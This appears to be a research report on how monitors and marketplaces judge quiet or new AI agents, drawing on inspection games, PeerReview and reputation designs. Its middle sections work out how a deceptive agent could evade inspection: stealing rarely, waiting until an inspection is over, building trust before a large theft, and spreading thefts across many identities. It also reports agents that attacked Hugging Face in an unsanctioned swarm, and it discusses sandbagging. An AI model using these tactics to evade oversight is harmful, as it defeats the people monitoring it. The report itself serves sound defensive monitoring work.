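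A seller with good news may also have reason to stay silent. Harbaugh and To (2005) model a buyer who already has some private information about the seller. Among sellers with a given piece of good news, the weakest gain the most by announcing it, so an announcement can suggest weakness. Sellers whom buyers already expect to be good may therefore say nothing. For example, if thousands of mass-produced agents advertise that they passed a basic format check, an established security auditor might not advertise that its agent passed too. Harbaugh and To find that such sellers can benefit if a third party publishes the news or a rule requires every seller to disclose it.

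CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds the case where a firm doesn't know what its audience wants. For example, an operator might have a log showing that its agent stops to ask permission every few minutes. Some clients would find that reassuring and others annoying, so publishing the log is risky.

### How people respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure argument on people. In a simple game, senders could reveal or withhold private information, and receivers had to act on what they were told or on the sender's silence.

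Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of it. The senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were right on average.

The receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that experience can correct it. But clients of AI agents may not get much feedback, since many x402 buyers pay a given seller only once. Clients also get feedback only on the agents they hire, so a client who distrusts silent agents too much may never learn that.

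The experiment shows that people can be too lenient about silence when disclosure is easy and everyone has something to disclose. Newcomers may have nothing to disclose, so this result may not apply to them.

### Why a slow machine looks like a dead one

Networked computers have a simpler version of the same problem. When one machine sends a message and gets no answer, the other may have crashed, or its answer may still be on the way.

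Without some assumption about timing, a sender that gets no reply can't tell whether the other machine has failed or is just slow. Suppose the sender decides that a machine has failed if no reply arrives within ten seconds. A working machine on a congested network might take eleven. At ten seconds, the sender has received nothing in either case. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because a reply could always take longer still.

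A monitor can tell a faulty machine from a slow one if delays have a firm limit. If messages never take more than two seconds each way and a working machine always answers within one second, six seconds without a reply proves a fault. Nobody can guarantee such limits on the open internet, so monitors pick a deadline and accept some errors. A shorter deadline catches faulty machines sooner but flags more working ones by mistake.

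AI agents can have harmless reasons to reply much more slowly than computers on a network. The program that most Moltbook agents use wakes them every 30 minutes by default. If a monitor messages an honest agent with this schedule at a random time and waits ten minutes for a reply, the agent will sleep through the whole wait about two-thirds of the time. By the limit given earlier, a missed reply could then multiply the odds of harm by at most 1.5.

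If the monitor waited 40 minutes, nearly every honest agent on the default schedule would have had a chance to answer, so silence would be more informative. But an operator can set the agent to wake only once a day, and the monitor may have no way to know that.

### "Suspected" and "exposed" in PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of machines that don't trust each other. The system handles the uncertainty about silence by using two separate labels. A machine is "suspected" while it fails to answer a message it should have answered, and "exposed" if another machine holds proof that it broke the rules.

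The system works roughly like this:

1. Each node keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. Each entry includes a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it, so changing an old entry would change every later code.
2. Whenever two nodes exchange a message, each gives the other a signed copy of its latest code. Neither can later deny the exchange or quietly rewrite its log.
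3. Every node has a few witnesses, which are other nodes that regularly ask for its log. They feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the node's software and compare the outputs. A mismatch exposes the node, and any other node can check the evidence.
4. If a node doesn't answer, the other party sends a challenge to the node's witnesses, who forward it. Without a response, they mark the node as suspected. The suspicion ends when the node answers every outstanding challenge.

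Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a server that has 10 units of storage to lend. If it grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another at the same time, the two signed messages together prove that it broke the rules, although each looks fine on its own. If a client borrows 5 units and doesn't return them for a long time, the server can only suspect it, because the client may be faulty or its message may be late.

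PeerReview guarantees that correct nodes, meaning those that follow the rules, never expose one another and do not suspect one another forever. If a node never acknowledges a correct node's message, every correct node will eventually suspect it and keep suspecting it for as long as it stays silent. If a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect that node or an accomplice.

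PeerReview offers stronger protections than a reputation score. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that systems such as EigenTrust typically detect only repeated misbehaviour, and that a group of faulty nodes can denounce a correct one. In PeerReview, one provable offence is enough to expose a node, but other nodes' opinions are not.

Low activity alone doesn't make a node suspect either. A node becomes suspect only if it fails to answer a specific message, so the specialist could go six months without a job and remain trusted, as long as it kept answering its witnesses.

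However, the guarantee against permanent suspicion still allows temporary suspicion, and correct nodes can refuse to deal with a suspected node until it responds. An honest agent that was offline for a month could lose a month's business. The guarantee also assumes that messages between correct nodes eventually get through. A sandbox that blocks all outside messages breaks this assumption, so an honest agent inside one could stay suspected indefinitely.

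Nodes can't keep their logs forever, and a node that was suspected but never exposed may become trusted again once the relevant entries are deleted. Haeberlen and colleagues consider this a small risk because a faulty node would have to stay silent after each offence for the whole retention period, which they suggest should be months. An exposed node stays exposed, since the proof doesn't depend on the deleted entries.

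PeerReview can't expose a node for silence alone, and it can't detect harm that the rules allow. For example, a member of a storage network who contributes nothing breaks no rule if the network doesn't require contributions. The designers could fix that by setting a minimum contribution. Similarly, the operators of a marketplace could state which requests agents must answer, and by when, before counting silence against them.

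Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, an email system and a system for distributing data to many machines. Parts of it would be hard to apply to AI agents. The replay step requires software that always produces the same output from the same input, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so an honest agent's replay could differ from its log. There is also no reference copy of a well-behaved agent to compare it with. PeerReview also requires each node to have an identity that it can't easily replace, which the ERC-8004 registries don't provide.

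Signed logs and the two labels would carry over more easily. A marketplace could show "has not answered since 3 March" separately from "caught copying client data", instead of lowering one score for both.

A later paper, *Polygraph* (2021), reports no generic way to obtain definitive evidence of guilt in every distributed system. It concentrates on one task, in which machines have to agree on a decision even though some may cheat. AI agents do far more varied work, so monitoring them will probably raise many suspicions that can't be settled.

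### Innocent silence among language models

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence about language-model agents that contribute little. They had groups of agents, typically three, five or seven, answer questions on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. In most tasks, each agent answered alone in the first round, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds.

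Out of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues used language models to label what went wrong in the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. In 186 of them (5.8%), they found "low-signal contribution or non-participation", meaning that an agent added little, repeated others, abstained or returned a blank answer.

These were failures of communication, and the study doesn't show that any involved deceit. The researchers gave some agents roles such as "Skeptic" or "Verifier" but describe no saboteurs. The study therefore gives examples of innocent silence but doesn't show how often harmful agents are silent, which a comparison would require.

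The figure of 186 also understates how often agents failed to give an answer. In the six subject areas outside programming, 46% of debates contained at least one answer of "unknown". Of these answers, 37% were blank, and in another 53% the agent gave some reasoning but no conclusion. A monitor that treated every "unknown" as a sign of sabotage would have flagged at least one agent in nearly half of these debates.

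How long an agent stayed undecided depended heavily on the task. An agent that answered "unknown" gave a definite answer in the next round 75% of the time on finance questions, but only 11% of the time on medical questions. Agents with no tools or assigned roles seemed the most likely to stay undecided. A monitor could easily mistake a lack of evidence about the question for reluctance to cooperate.

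The label for low contribution was also more common in larger groups, applying to 14.7% of failed seven-agent debates and 4.4% of the other failed debates. A larger group has more members who might be quiet, but that alone would raise the rate from 4.4% to about 10% at most. Size may not be the cause, because the larger groups also included additional models, and Pitre and colleagues didn't run the larger groups on the finance and programming tasks. Either way, a monitor that learned what is normal from small groups could flag too many agents in large ones.

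It isn't clear that quiet agents made the groups fail. When Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates, they found communication problems of any kind in 35% of them, compared with 18% of failed ones. They attribute the higher rate partly to the labelling instructions for successful debates, which picked up more minor issues. They don't give a separate comparison for low contribution.

The agents ran on open models, some very small. The most capable current models would probably return fewer blank answers, but they may still have good reason to answer "unknown". Penalising that answer would encourage agents to guess, which Pitre and colleagues found to be common already, with unsupported assumptions or guesses appearing in 764 of the failed debates.

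### Talkative players in Mafia

People don't always treat the quietest member of a group as the most suspicious. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 online games of Mafia, each with 7 to 12 players, one of them a language model. The human players knew that a model was playing but not which player it was.

In Mafia, two or three players secretly belong to the mafia, and the others are bystanders. During each "day", everyone discusses who the mafia might be and votes one player out. During each "night", the mafia removes a bystander. The bystanders win by voting out the whole mafia, and the mafia wins by outnumbering them.

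The players most often voted out the person who had sent the most messages that day. Eckhaus and colleagues had expected that both constant talk and complete silence could look suspicious, so they prompted the model to speak up when it had sent less than its fair share of messages and to hold back when it had sent more. It averaged 4.3 messages a day, compared with 4.5 for people, and won about as often as they did.

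The result is a counterexample to the idea that silence always attracts suspicion, but it is weak evidence for any general rule. The games had about 100 day and night phases in total, which implies only 50 or 60 votes, and these aren't fully independent because many people played more than once. Eckhaus and colleagues present the pattern in a chart without a statistical test.

It is also unclear whether talking a lot makes players look guilty or whether accused players talk more because they have to defend themselves. The chart shows whom the players suspected, not whether they were right. Voting out talkative players is a good strategy only if the mafia talk more than the bystanders, and the study doesn't report whether they did.

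Most of the votes came from people judging short chat messages, in daytime discussions that could be as brief as two minutes. An automated monitor may be able to examine tool calls, payments and months of logs, and it may not respond to talkativeness as people do. These 21 games therefore can't show whether such a monitor would misjudge a quiet or talkative agent.

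## Does a deceptive agent gain by staying quiet?

Staying quiet helps a deceptive agent most when one or two harmful acts would achieve its goal and the monitor gives access to agents with little or no record. Otherwise, the agent will often do better by working honestly first and cheating later. Acting less gives the monitor fewer chances to catch the agent, but it also earns the agent less trust and access and limits the harm it can do.

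Most of the argument rests on game theory and arithmetic. The best direct evidence about AI agents comes from an incident in July 2026. The harmful agents in that incident were very active, and the investigators did not study the quiet agents, which were the majority.

### How the risk grows with each harmful act

Suppose a monitor inspects 5% of all acts at random, and an inspection always reveals whether an act is harmful. If an agent commits n harmful acts, the monitor catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

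| Harmful acts | Chance of catching at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Honest jobs don't add to this risk, because an inspector who looks at one finds nothing wrong. An agent that does 49 honest jobs and commits one theft has the same 5% risk as an agent that only commits one theft. A thief can therefore lower its risk here by stealing less often, but not by doing fewer honest jobs.

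Working less can make a deceptive agent more likely to be caught if the monitor gives every agent the same number of inspections. Suppose the monitor inspects one random job per agent each month. An agent that steals on its only job that month is certain to have the theft inspected, while an agent that steals on one of 50 jobs has a 2% chance.

The number of harmful acts worth risking depends on what the agent stands to lose. Suppose each theft brings in $10, the monitor inspects 5% of acts, and the agent forfeits everything if it is caught even once. After n thefts, it keeps $10n with probability 0.95ⁿ. One theft yields $9.50 on average, 20 yield about $72, and 50 yield only about $38. The agent gains most from 19 or 20 thefts, or from three or four if the monitor inspects 25% of acts.

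A deceptive agent gains most from staying quiet when its goal takes a single harmful act, such as copying one password, because it has no reason to do anything more.

Some harm lasts, so later inspections can still find it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit, and 69% over three yearly audits. An agent that hides a flaw in a client's program and then goes quiet faces the same risk, which grows with each inspection. But if a theft leaves no lasting sign, an inspector who misses it may never get another chance to find it.

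### The inspection game

A monitor that knows what an agent could gain by cheating can work out how often it needs to inspect. Game theorists began studying such problems in the 1960s for arms control, according to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's survey *Inspection Games* (1995).

In the simplest version, an agent that cheats gains G if nobody inspects. If the monitor does inspect, the agent gets nothing from cheating and loses F, which could be a fine, a deposit or future business. An honest agent gains and loses nothing. If the monitor inspects with probability p, cheating earns an average of

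(1 − p)G − pF = G − p(G + F)

The expected gain is zero when p = G/(G + F). With G = $10 and F = $90, the monitor has to inspect 10% of the time to remove the gain. If it inspects only 5% of the time, each theft still earns $5 on average.

The required inspection rate is higher if inspections can miss harm. If an inspection finds harm with probability d, the rate becomes G/(d(G + F)). With d at 80%, the monitor has to inspect 12.5% of acts instead of 10%. With d at 10%, it has to inspect every act, and with d below 10%, even that is not enough. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which works out audit policies for agents that respond strategically, leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

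Inspections also cost money, which gives the monitor a reason to skip them. Suppose each one costs $1, and catching a theft saves $50. A monitor that decides case by case would inspect only if it thought at least 2% of acts were thefts. If every agent behaved, it would stop inspecting, and theft would become profitable again. A monitor avoids this cycle if it can commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 10% of acts, whatever it finds.

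*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two language models. A "solver" answers questions, and an "auditor" decides whether to have an answer checked. The paper assumes that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but not that the solver consciously weighs up penalties.

In their version, the solver keeps its gain from misbehaving even if the auditor catches it. The balancing audit rate is therefore that gain divided by the gap between the solver's reward and its punishment. With a gain of 10 and a gap of 100, the auditor checks 10% of answers. If a harsher punishment widens the gap to 200, the rate drops to 5%.

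The solver's behaviour may not improve, though. At the balance point, the share of good answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The solver's punishment doesn't appear in this formula, so a harsher punishment leads to fewer audits but the same amount of misbehaviour. To get more good answers, the designer would have to change the auditor's incentives, for example by making audits easier to carry out.

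In theory, training doesn't reliably settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%. The result suggests that changing incentives can improve behaviour, but the task was writing correct code, and no test included an agent waiting quietly for a chance to steal.

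### Why rare, high-stakes acts escape inspection

A monitor that samples 5% of all agent activity mostly checks whatever agents do most often. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an agent can do more harm the more access it has and the higher the stakes of its task. An agent's access and the stakes of its task don't depend on how often it acts.

Suppose a marketplace handles 20,000 jobs a month. A dishonest agent could steal $1 on each of 19,900 small jobs and $900 on each of 100 large ones. An agent loses $100 if the monitor catches it on either kind of job.

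| | Small jobs | Large jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of jobs | 19,900 | 100 |
| Inspection rate needed | 1% | 90% |
| Inspections needed | 197 | 90 |
| Inspections if the monitor samples 5% of all jobs | 995 | 5 |

The 5% sample uses 1,000 inspections, yet a theft on a large job still earns $850 on average. If the monitor inspected higher-stakes jobs more often, it could remove the gain from both kinds of theft with fewer than 300 inspections.

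The specialist from the marketplace example does rare jobs that put a lot of money at risk. If the monitor samples 5% of jobs, there is an 81% chance that it has inspected none of the specialist's four. It has probably inspected about 25 of the busy agent's 500. An operator who wanted to steal from a payment system could pose as a specialist and expect very little inspection.

Inspecting agents according to the stakes of their work would also mean checking honest specialists more often than other agents. The checks would take up some of their time and reduce their privacy, but each one would add evidence to a sparse record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise favours directing audits to where faults are most likely.

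### Waiting until an inspection is over

An agent that can tell when a monitor has inspected it may gain a lot by waiting. Suppose a monitor can inspect an agent only once a year, and the agent plans a single theft with G = $10 and F = $90, as before.

If the monitor picks a month at random and the agent can't tell when the inspection happens, the agent has a 1 in 12 chance of choosing the same month. The theft earns $1.67 on average.

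If the agent can see the inspection, it can behave well until the inspection is over and then steal without being caught. It misses its chance only if the monitor inspects in December. The agent earns $9.17 on average this way.

The monitor can do better by saving its inspection for December almost half the time, so that the threat lasts longer. Even with the best schedule, an agent that can see inspections earns $5.24 on average, about three times what it would earn if it couldn't see them.

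Real monitors can usually inspect more than once a year, but AI agents may sometimes recognise an inspection, as Kaur warned about evaluations. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises an inspection doesn't need to limit its activity the rest of the time. Staying quiet helps only if the agent can't tell an inspection from an ordinary job and has to wait for better information.

### Staying quiet or earning trust first

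Many monitors won't give an agent with a thin record anything worth stealing. Instead of staying quiet, a deceptive agent can do honest work until a client trusts it with a large job. Two of the men who tried to sell the fake painting on eBay built trust this way, through honest sales. Clients pay for the honest work, and inspecting it reveals nothing wrong. The main drawback is the time and effort it takes to do the jobs well.

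A good record also gives the agent something to lose, so F in the inspection game is larger for an agent that expects years of further business. A newcomer may lose only the price of a new identity, since its operator can start again under another name (whitewashing).

| Agent and job | Gain from theft (G) | Loss if caught (F) | Inspection rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer, small job | $10 | $1 | 91% |
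| Established agent, small job | $10 | $990 | 1% |
| Established agent, large job | $10,000 | $990 | 91% |

The established agent has little reason to steal $10, so the monitor can safely inspect its small jobs less often. But the agent's record isn't valuable enough to deter it from stealing $10,000. The monitor needs to inspect a job where the agent could steal that much as often as a newcomer's small job, even if the agent's score is excellent.

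In some models of regulation, the regulator deliberately rewards a good record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe economic models, including Harrington's from 1988, in which a regulator decides how often to inspect a firm based on its past performance. A firm can then have good reason to follow the rules even if the expected penalty is low, because breaking them would bring more inspections later.

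Basing inspection rates on an agent's record works less well against an agent that plans to cheat once and leave. If a clean record lowers its inspection rate from 20% to 2%, the monitor is a tenth as likely to catch it cheating. The threat of more inspections afterwards doesn't deter an agent that will already have left. This is an inference from models of firms, not a result from tests on AI agents.

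An operator can also spread its harm across many quiet agents. Suppose it runs 50 new agents that each steal $10 once, and the monitor inspects 5% of jobs. The monitor will probably catch two or three of them. If each lost identity costs the operator $1, it still makes about $470 on average. A single agent that tried the same 50 thefts and had to stop when caught would make about $175. The monitor would have to link the accounts to detect that one operator was behind all 50 thefts.

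Whether a deceptive agent gains by staying quiet depends on how the monitor treats missing evidence. Staying quiet tends to help if newcomers start with a score high enough for admission, or if the monitor counts an account's age in its favour regardless of what the account has done. It also helps agents with bad records if scores drift back towards neutral during inactivity. Anomaly detectors that give a neutral score to anything they can't measure have the same weakness.

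A deceptive agent tends to gain by earning trust before it steals if the monitor requires a long record, as it does when it ranks agents by a lower confidence bound. The agent gains most if good work on small jobs counts fully towards qualifying for large ones. It gains less if only jobs with similar stakes count, because it has to pass up several valuable thefts to qualify for the next one.

### The busy agents in the Hugging Face incident

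In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

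OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, an average of nearly 60 each. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

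These agents didn't try to avoid notice, and heavy activity had already attracted attention once. On 4 July, so many agents were using an internal software store that it broke down, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents had set up the new message board by the following evening. High activity can therefore expose agents, but this depends on somebody watching the right place and on how they respond.

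The incident doesn't show that harmful agents are usually busy. Wijk and colleagues note that their analysis of activity includes only agents that used the board at some point. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied, which OpenAI supplied, came from a search for signs of contact with the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 agents would be 6% of them.

The others may have completed their tasks honestly, never found the board, or misbehaved alone. Nobody has published an analysis of the quiet majority that distinguishes these possibilities. Comparing the 700 attackers with the board's other users can't distinguish them either, because all of those agents left a trace by using the board.

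The high participation rate is also limited evidence of how AI agents behave in general. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Hundreds of near-identical agents made similar choices in similar situations, and a different model might well have behaved differently.

At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent was probably doing something malicious. Wijk and colleagues report only this case and don't count how many others declined. More than 90% of the 533 longer-term users joined quickly, so up to about 50 didn't, possibly for reasons unrelated to ethics.

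A monitor that saw only the board could hardly tell an agent that refused from one that hadn't noticed the attack. It would have to read the agent's reasoning. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what others were doing, but none that tried. An honest agent's silence can therefore leave a monitor without a warning it needs.

### Do AI agents choose to do nothing?

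None of the studies described so far shows an AI agent choosing inactivity to avoid scrutiny. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found that many agents reasoned about getting past automated checks, but that reasoning about avoiding human notice was rare and weak.

The closest case was an agent that considered not posting a method on the board for now. It seemed to worry that other agents would use the method and prompt somebody to fix the weakness. The agent was reasoning strategically about keeping quiet, but only about one message, and it was otherwise active. Wijk and colleagues, who relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, warn that the searches could have missed stronger examples.

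There is better evidence that models can deliberately perform badly, or "sandbag". The UK's AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes do this when prompted, but had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A sandbagging agent still does the task and leaves a trace, so sandbagging differs from inactivity, but the two can overlap. If an agent doing a security review notices a flaw and deliberately says nothing, its silence is the harmful act, and an inspector who checks only its tool calls may find nothing wrong.

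Training can also make a model inactive without any deception. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor, it ended up declining to answer almost every problem, probably because declining was safer than risking a penalty for a wrong answer. A monitor that saw only the result might suspect the model of hiding its abilities, even though the model had learned this behavior from its rewards.

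Telling these cases apart requires finding out why an agent did nothing, and the obvious evidence is the agent's written reasoning. But models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so a short trace is now weaker evidence about an agent than it used to be.

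## How can a monitor treat thin records better?

When a monitor can't tell why an agent is quiet, it can label the agent as unknown, limit the damage the agent could do, rely on what others know about it, or collect new evidence. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from proposed designs and simulations, with some data on people and on real payments. Developers often test what AI agents can do, but there is little direct evidence that any of these remedies improves decisions about quiet agents.

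### An "unknown" category

*Tempting the Agent* separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind it. A marketplace that tracks both can stop labeling every agent "good" or "bad".

A monitor can calculate the range of success rates that fit an agent's record. It can then classify the agent as acceptable if the whole range is above the marketplace's minimum, unacceptable if the whole range is below it, and unknown otherwise. This table uses the 95% Wilson interval and a minimum of 75%.

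| Agent | Plausible success rate | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busy agent (460 good jobs of 500) | 89–94% | acceptable |
| Specialist (4 of 4) | 51–100% | unknown |
| Newcomer (no jobs) | 0–100% | unknown |
| Failed its only job | 0–79% | unknown |
| Failed 40 of 60 jobs | 23–46% | unacceptable |

The Beta formula gives the last two agents nearly the same score, but here only the one with a long bad record is unacceptable.

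The label is very easy to add, but it reduces errors only if the monitor has a separate response for unknown agents. A marketplace would still shut out the specialist if it blocked all unknown agents, or let in a thief if it gave them all full access.

A monitor can also choose its scoring rule based on how much evidence it has. Johnson tested this indirectly with data on people, using 1,670 notes from Community Notes, a programme in which users of the social network X rate notes attached to posts. Johnson's method gives more weight to raters with good track records. On notes with 5–15 ratings, it matched the programme's own decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority vote. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it did worse, matching 95.0% of the time compared with 98.2% for the majority vote. The gain on notes with few ratings is about three notes out of 198, so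 it only weakly supports switching rules.

### Checking that an agent is live

Many registry entries have no working agent behind them, so a monitor should check for one before it interprets a lack of ratings. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, distinguishes two server checks that would also suit agents. A liveness check shows only that a program still responds. A smoke test shows that it can complete one important task from start to finish, though not that it will keep working well.

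*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed specification, has agents report on themselves. When an agent registers, it states how often it will send a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. Heartbeats can be at most 300 seconds apart. The agent can also give the monitor an address to test.

Heartbeats would let clients tell the specialist from an abandoned entry during the six months between its jobs. A thief's program can send them too, so they wouldn't show that the specialist is honest. Checking for heartbeats would therefore filter out placeholders but do little to reduce the number of deceptive agents a monitor misses.

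A heartbeat check is easy for operators, but some honest agents would fail it. A sandbox may block heartbeats, and an agent that wakes every 30 minutes would miss the deadline unless the program that runs it sent heartbeats for it. A monitor should label an agent that fails the check "unknown" rather than treat the failure as evidence of harm.

### Small jobs for unproven agents

A client can use an agent without trusting it if little is at stake. Suppose that 5% of newcomers are thieves, and that a client gains $2 from a job if the agent is honest but loses the whole stake if it is a thief. With $10 at stake, the client earns an average of 0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × $10, or $1.40, by hiring a newcomer. With $1,000 at stake, the client loses an average of $48.10. The client breaks even at a stake of $38.

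*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes capping transaction values and requiring oversight for agents that have earned little trust. It also warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

Johnson's design for a shared knowledge base restricts newcomers' powers instead of their payments. Agents in the newcomer tier can contribute, but their work goes into a separate queue for closer checks, and they can't review or dispute other agents' work. They can still file urgent reports about illegal or immediately harmful content, which is sensible because a newcomer may be the first to notice it.

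The tier should reduce both the harm from bad newcomers and the pressure to reject good ones. But it makes extra work for reviewers and puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, which could last for years in the specialist's case. It is also vulnerable to fake identities. Johnson notes that each one has little influence, but thousands together could outweigh the most trusted agents. The simulation used a fixed population of 100 agents that no others could join, so it didn't test how the tier treats newcomers.

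### AgentValve's payment limits

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, describe a payment system in which the limit grows as an agent builds a record:

1. Agents extend trust to each other in fixed amounts of money. A few agents that the designers assume to be honest extend the first trust.
2. A new provider pays one of these agents' networks a non-refundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust. With a $10 fee, it can receive payments of up to $10.
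3. A client can pay a provider only if chains of trust with enough spare capacity connect them. The payment ties up that capacity.
4. If the client is satisfied, the capacity becomes free again and the client extends new trust equal to the payment. If the client is dissatisfied, the capacity disappears. If the client gives no feedback in time, the capacity becomes free but no new trust is added.

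At any moment, honest clients can lose no more to harmful providers than the total trust that honest agents have extended to those providers. Creating more fake agents doesn't raise this limit, much as it doesn't raise a fake provider's rating under Anduin.

The next table follows a newcomer that pays a $10 fee and always takes the largest job it can. To keep the example simple, every client can use all the trust that others have extended to the newcomer.

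| Approved jobs | Total paid for them | Largest next payment | Thief's gain from keeping that payment, minus the fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| 1 | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| 2 | $30 | $40 | $30 |
| 3 | $70 | $80 | $70 |
| 4 | $150 | $160 | $150 |

A thief that steals the first payment gets back only its fee. If it waits, it can steal as much as clients have already paid it for honest work.

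A designer could slow the limit's growth by adding only 10% of each approved payment to it. A thief could then gain only a tenth of what it had earned honestly. But an honest newcomer would need 25 jobs instead of four to reach a limit of $100. At two jobs a year, that would take more than 12 years instead of two.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve by adding up to 10,000 fake identities to a payment network. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simple reputation scores, but it didn't grow under AgentValve. The design guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

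AgentValve's effect on honest isolates is less certain. Zhang and colleagues built a network from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments of about $12 or less. In 44 cases, no combination of routes could carry the payment. Of the other 56 payments, AgentValve's limits on the length and number of routes blocked 6 at the loosest setting and 43 at the strictest. In denser simulated networks, where each agent had six outgoing links, nearly every payment went through if the limits allowed long enough routes and at least two routes per payment. AgentValve would therefore probably refuse many honest payments in a new, sparse market.

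Approving a typical payment also costs $0.04 to $0.21, while the median x402 payment is one cent, so the system makes more sense for larger purchases.

Its guarantee limits losses at any one moment, but not over time. If clients don't notice a theft before the feedback deadline, the capacity becomes free and the thief can use it again. The guarantee also covers only payments. If a client pays the specialist $100 to audit a program that handles $10 million, a limit on the fee doesn't protect the $10 million, so the client also has to limit the agent's access.

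### Endorsements

Established agents can vouch for an agent that has no record in the network. RepuLink, the system in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, calculates a newcomer's starting score as

(1 − α) × Σ (endorser's reputation × share of its endorsements given to the newcomer)

Here, α is the weight the system gives to past dealings. A newcomer has no past dealings, so without endorsers it starts at zero. An endorser that vouches equally for 100 agents gives each of them about a hundredth of its support.

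In the test on Epinions users mentioned earlier, three newcomers each had 50 endorsers. Most of the first newcomer's endorsers had high reputations, most of the second's had average ones and most of the third's had low ones. The newcomers' starting scores were high, moderate and low respectively. The formula makes this order almost inevitable, and the test did not follow the newcomers' behaviour afterwards, so the result doesn't show that endorsers' reputations predict how newcomers behave.

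RepuLink also makes endorsers share the consequences of how the agents they endorse behave. In a simulation, seven agents all started with a reputation score of 0.8. Three of them were equally reliable, each with 60% positive ratings. One endorsed a good agent, one endorsed a bad agent, and the third endorsed nobody, as a comparison. The agent that endorsed the good one finished at about 0.87, while the agent that endorsed the bad one finished at about 0.60.

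The threat of a penalty should discourage agents from selling endorsements to thieves. But the penalties and rewards depend on how much total feedback the endorsed agent receives. A quiet agent receives little, so endorsing it brings little risk or reward.

Endorsements can reduce false flags for newcomers with good connections. If endorsers check carefully, endorsements can also reduce the number of deceivers the monitor misses. They don't help an honest agent that nobody in the network knows. Its clients elsewhere could vouch for it, but this would help only if the monitor has some reason to trust them.

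### Judging an agent by its group

A monitor can also base its prior for a new agent on how similar agents have behaved. Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed a way to do this in 2010, before today's language-model agents, and developed it further in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (2013). In their approach, a software agent learns which visible features go with good or bad behaviour among the partners it knows. It then uses these "stereotypes" to judge strangers, and can share them with other agents. For today's agents, the features might include the developer, the underlying model and the tools.

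In *Data-Driven Trust Bootstrapping for Mobile Edge Computing-Based Industrial IoT Services*, Abeysekara and Dong (2025) describe a related method for connected devices such as traffic sensors. It uses data on similar services in the same area to predict how far to trust a little-known service. If an area has little data, the method borrows from nearby areas and gives more weight to those with more data. Abeysekara and Dong report that it worked well on two adapted real-world datasets.

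Group priors are easy to apply and can reduce both kinds of error on average, if the features do predict behaviour. But they underrate honest agents that are more reliable than their group. Suppose the specialist belongs to a group that succeeds 60% of the time, and the monitor gives the group average the weight of ten jobs. After four successes, the specialist scores 0.71, whereas it would score 0.93 in a group that succeeds 90% of the time. To reach 0.9, it would need 30 successes in total and no failures, which would take 15 years.

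A harmful agent can exploit the same method by copying the visible features of a trusted group. The features may also be nearly meaningless, like the trading-agent description in more than a quarter of ERC-8004 registrations.

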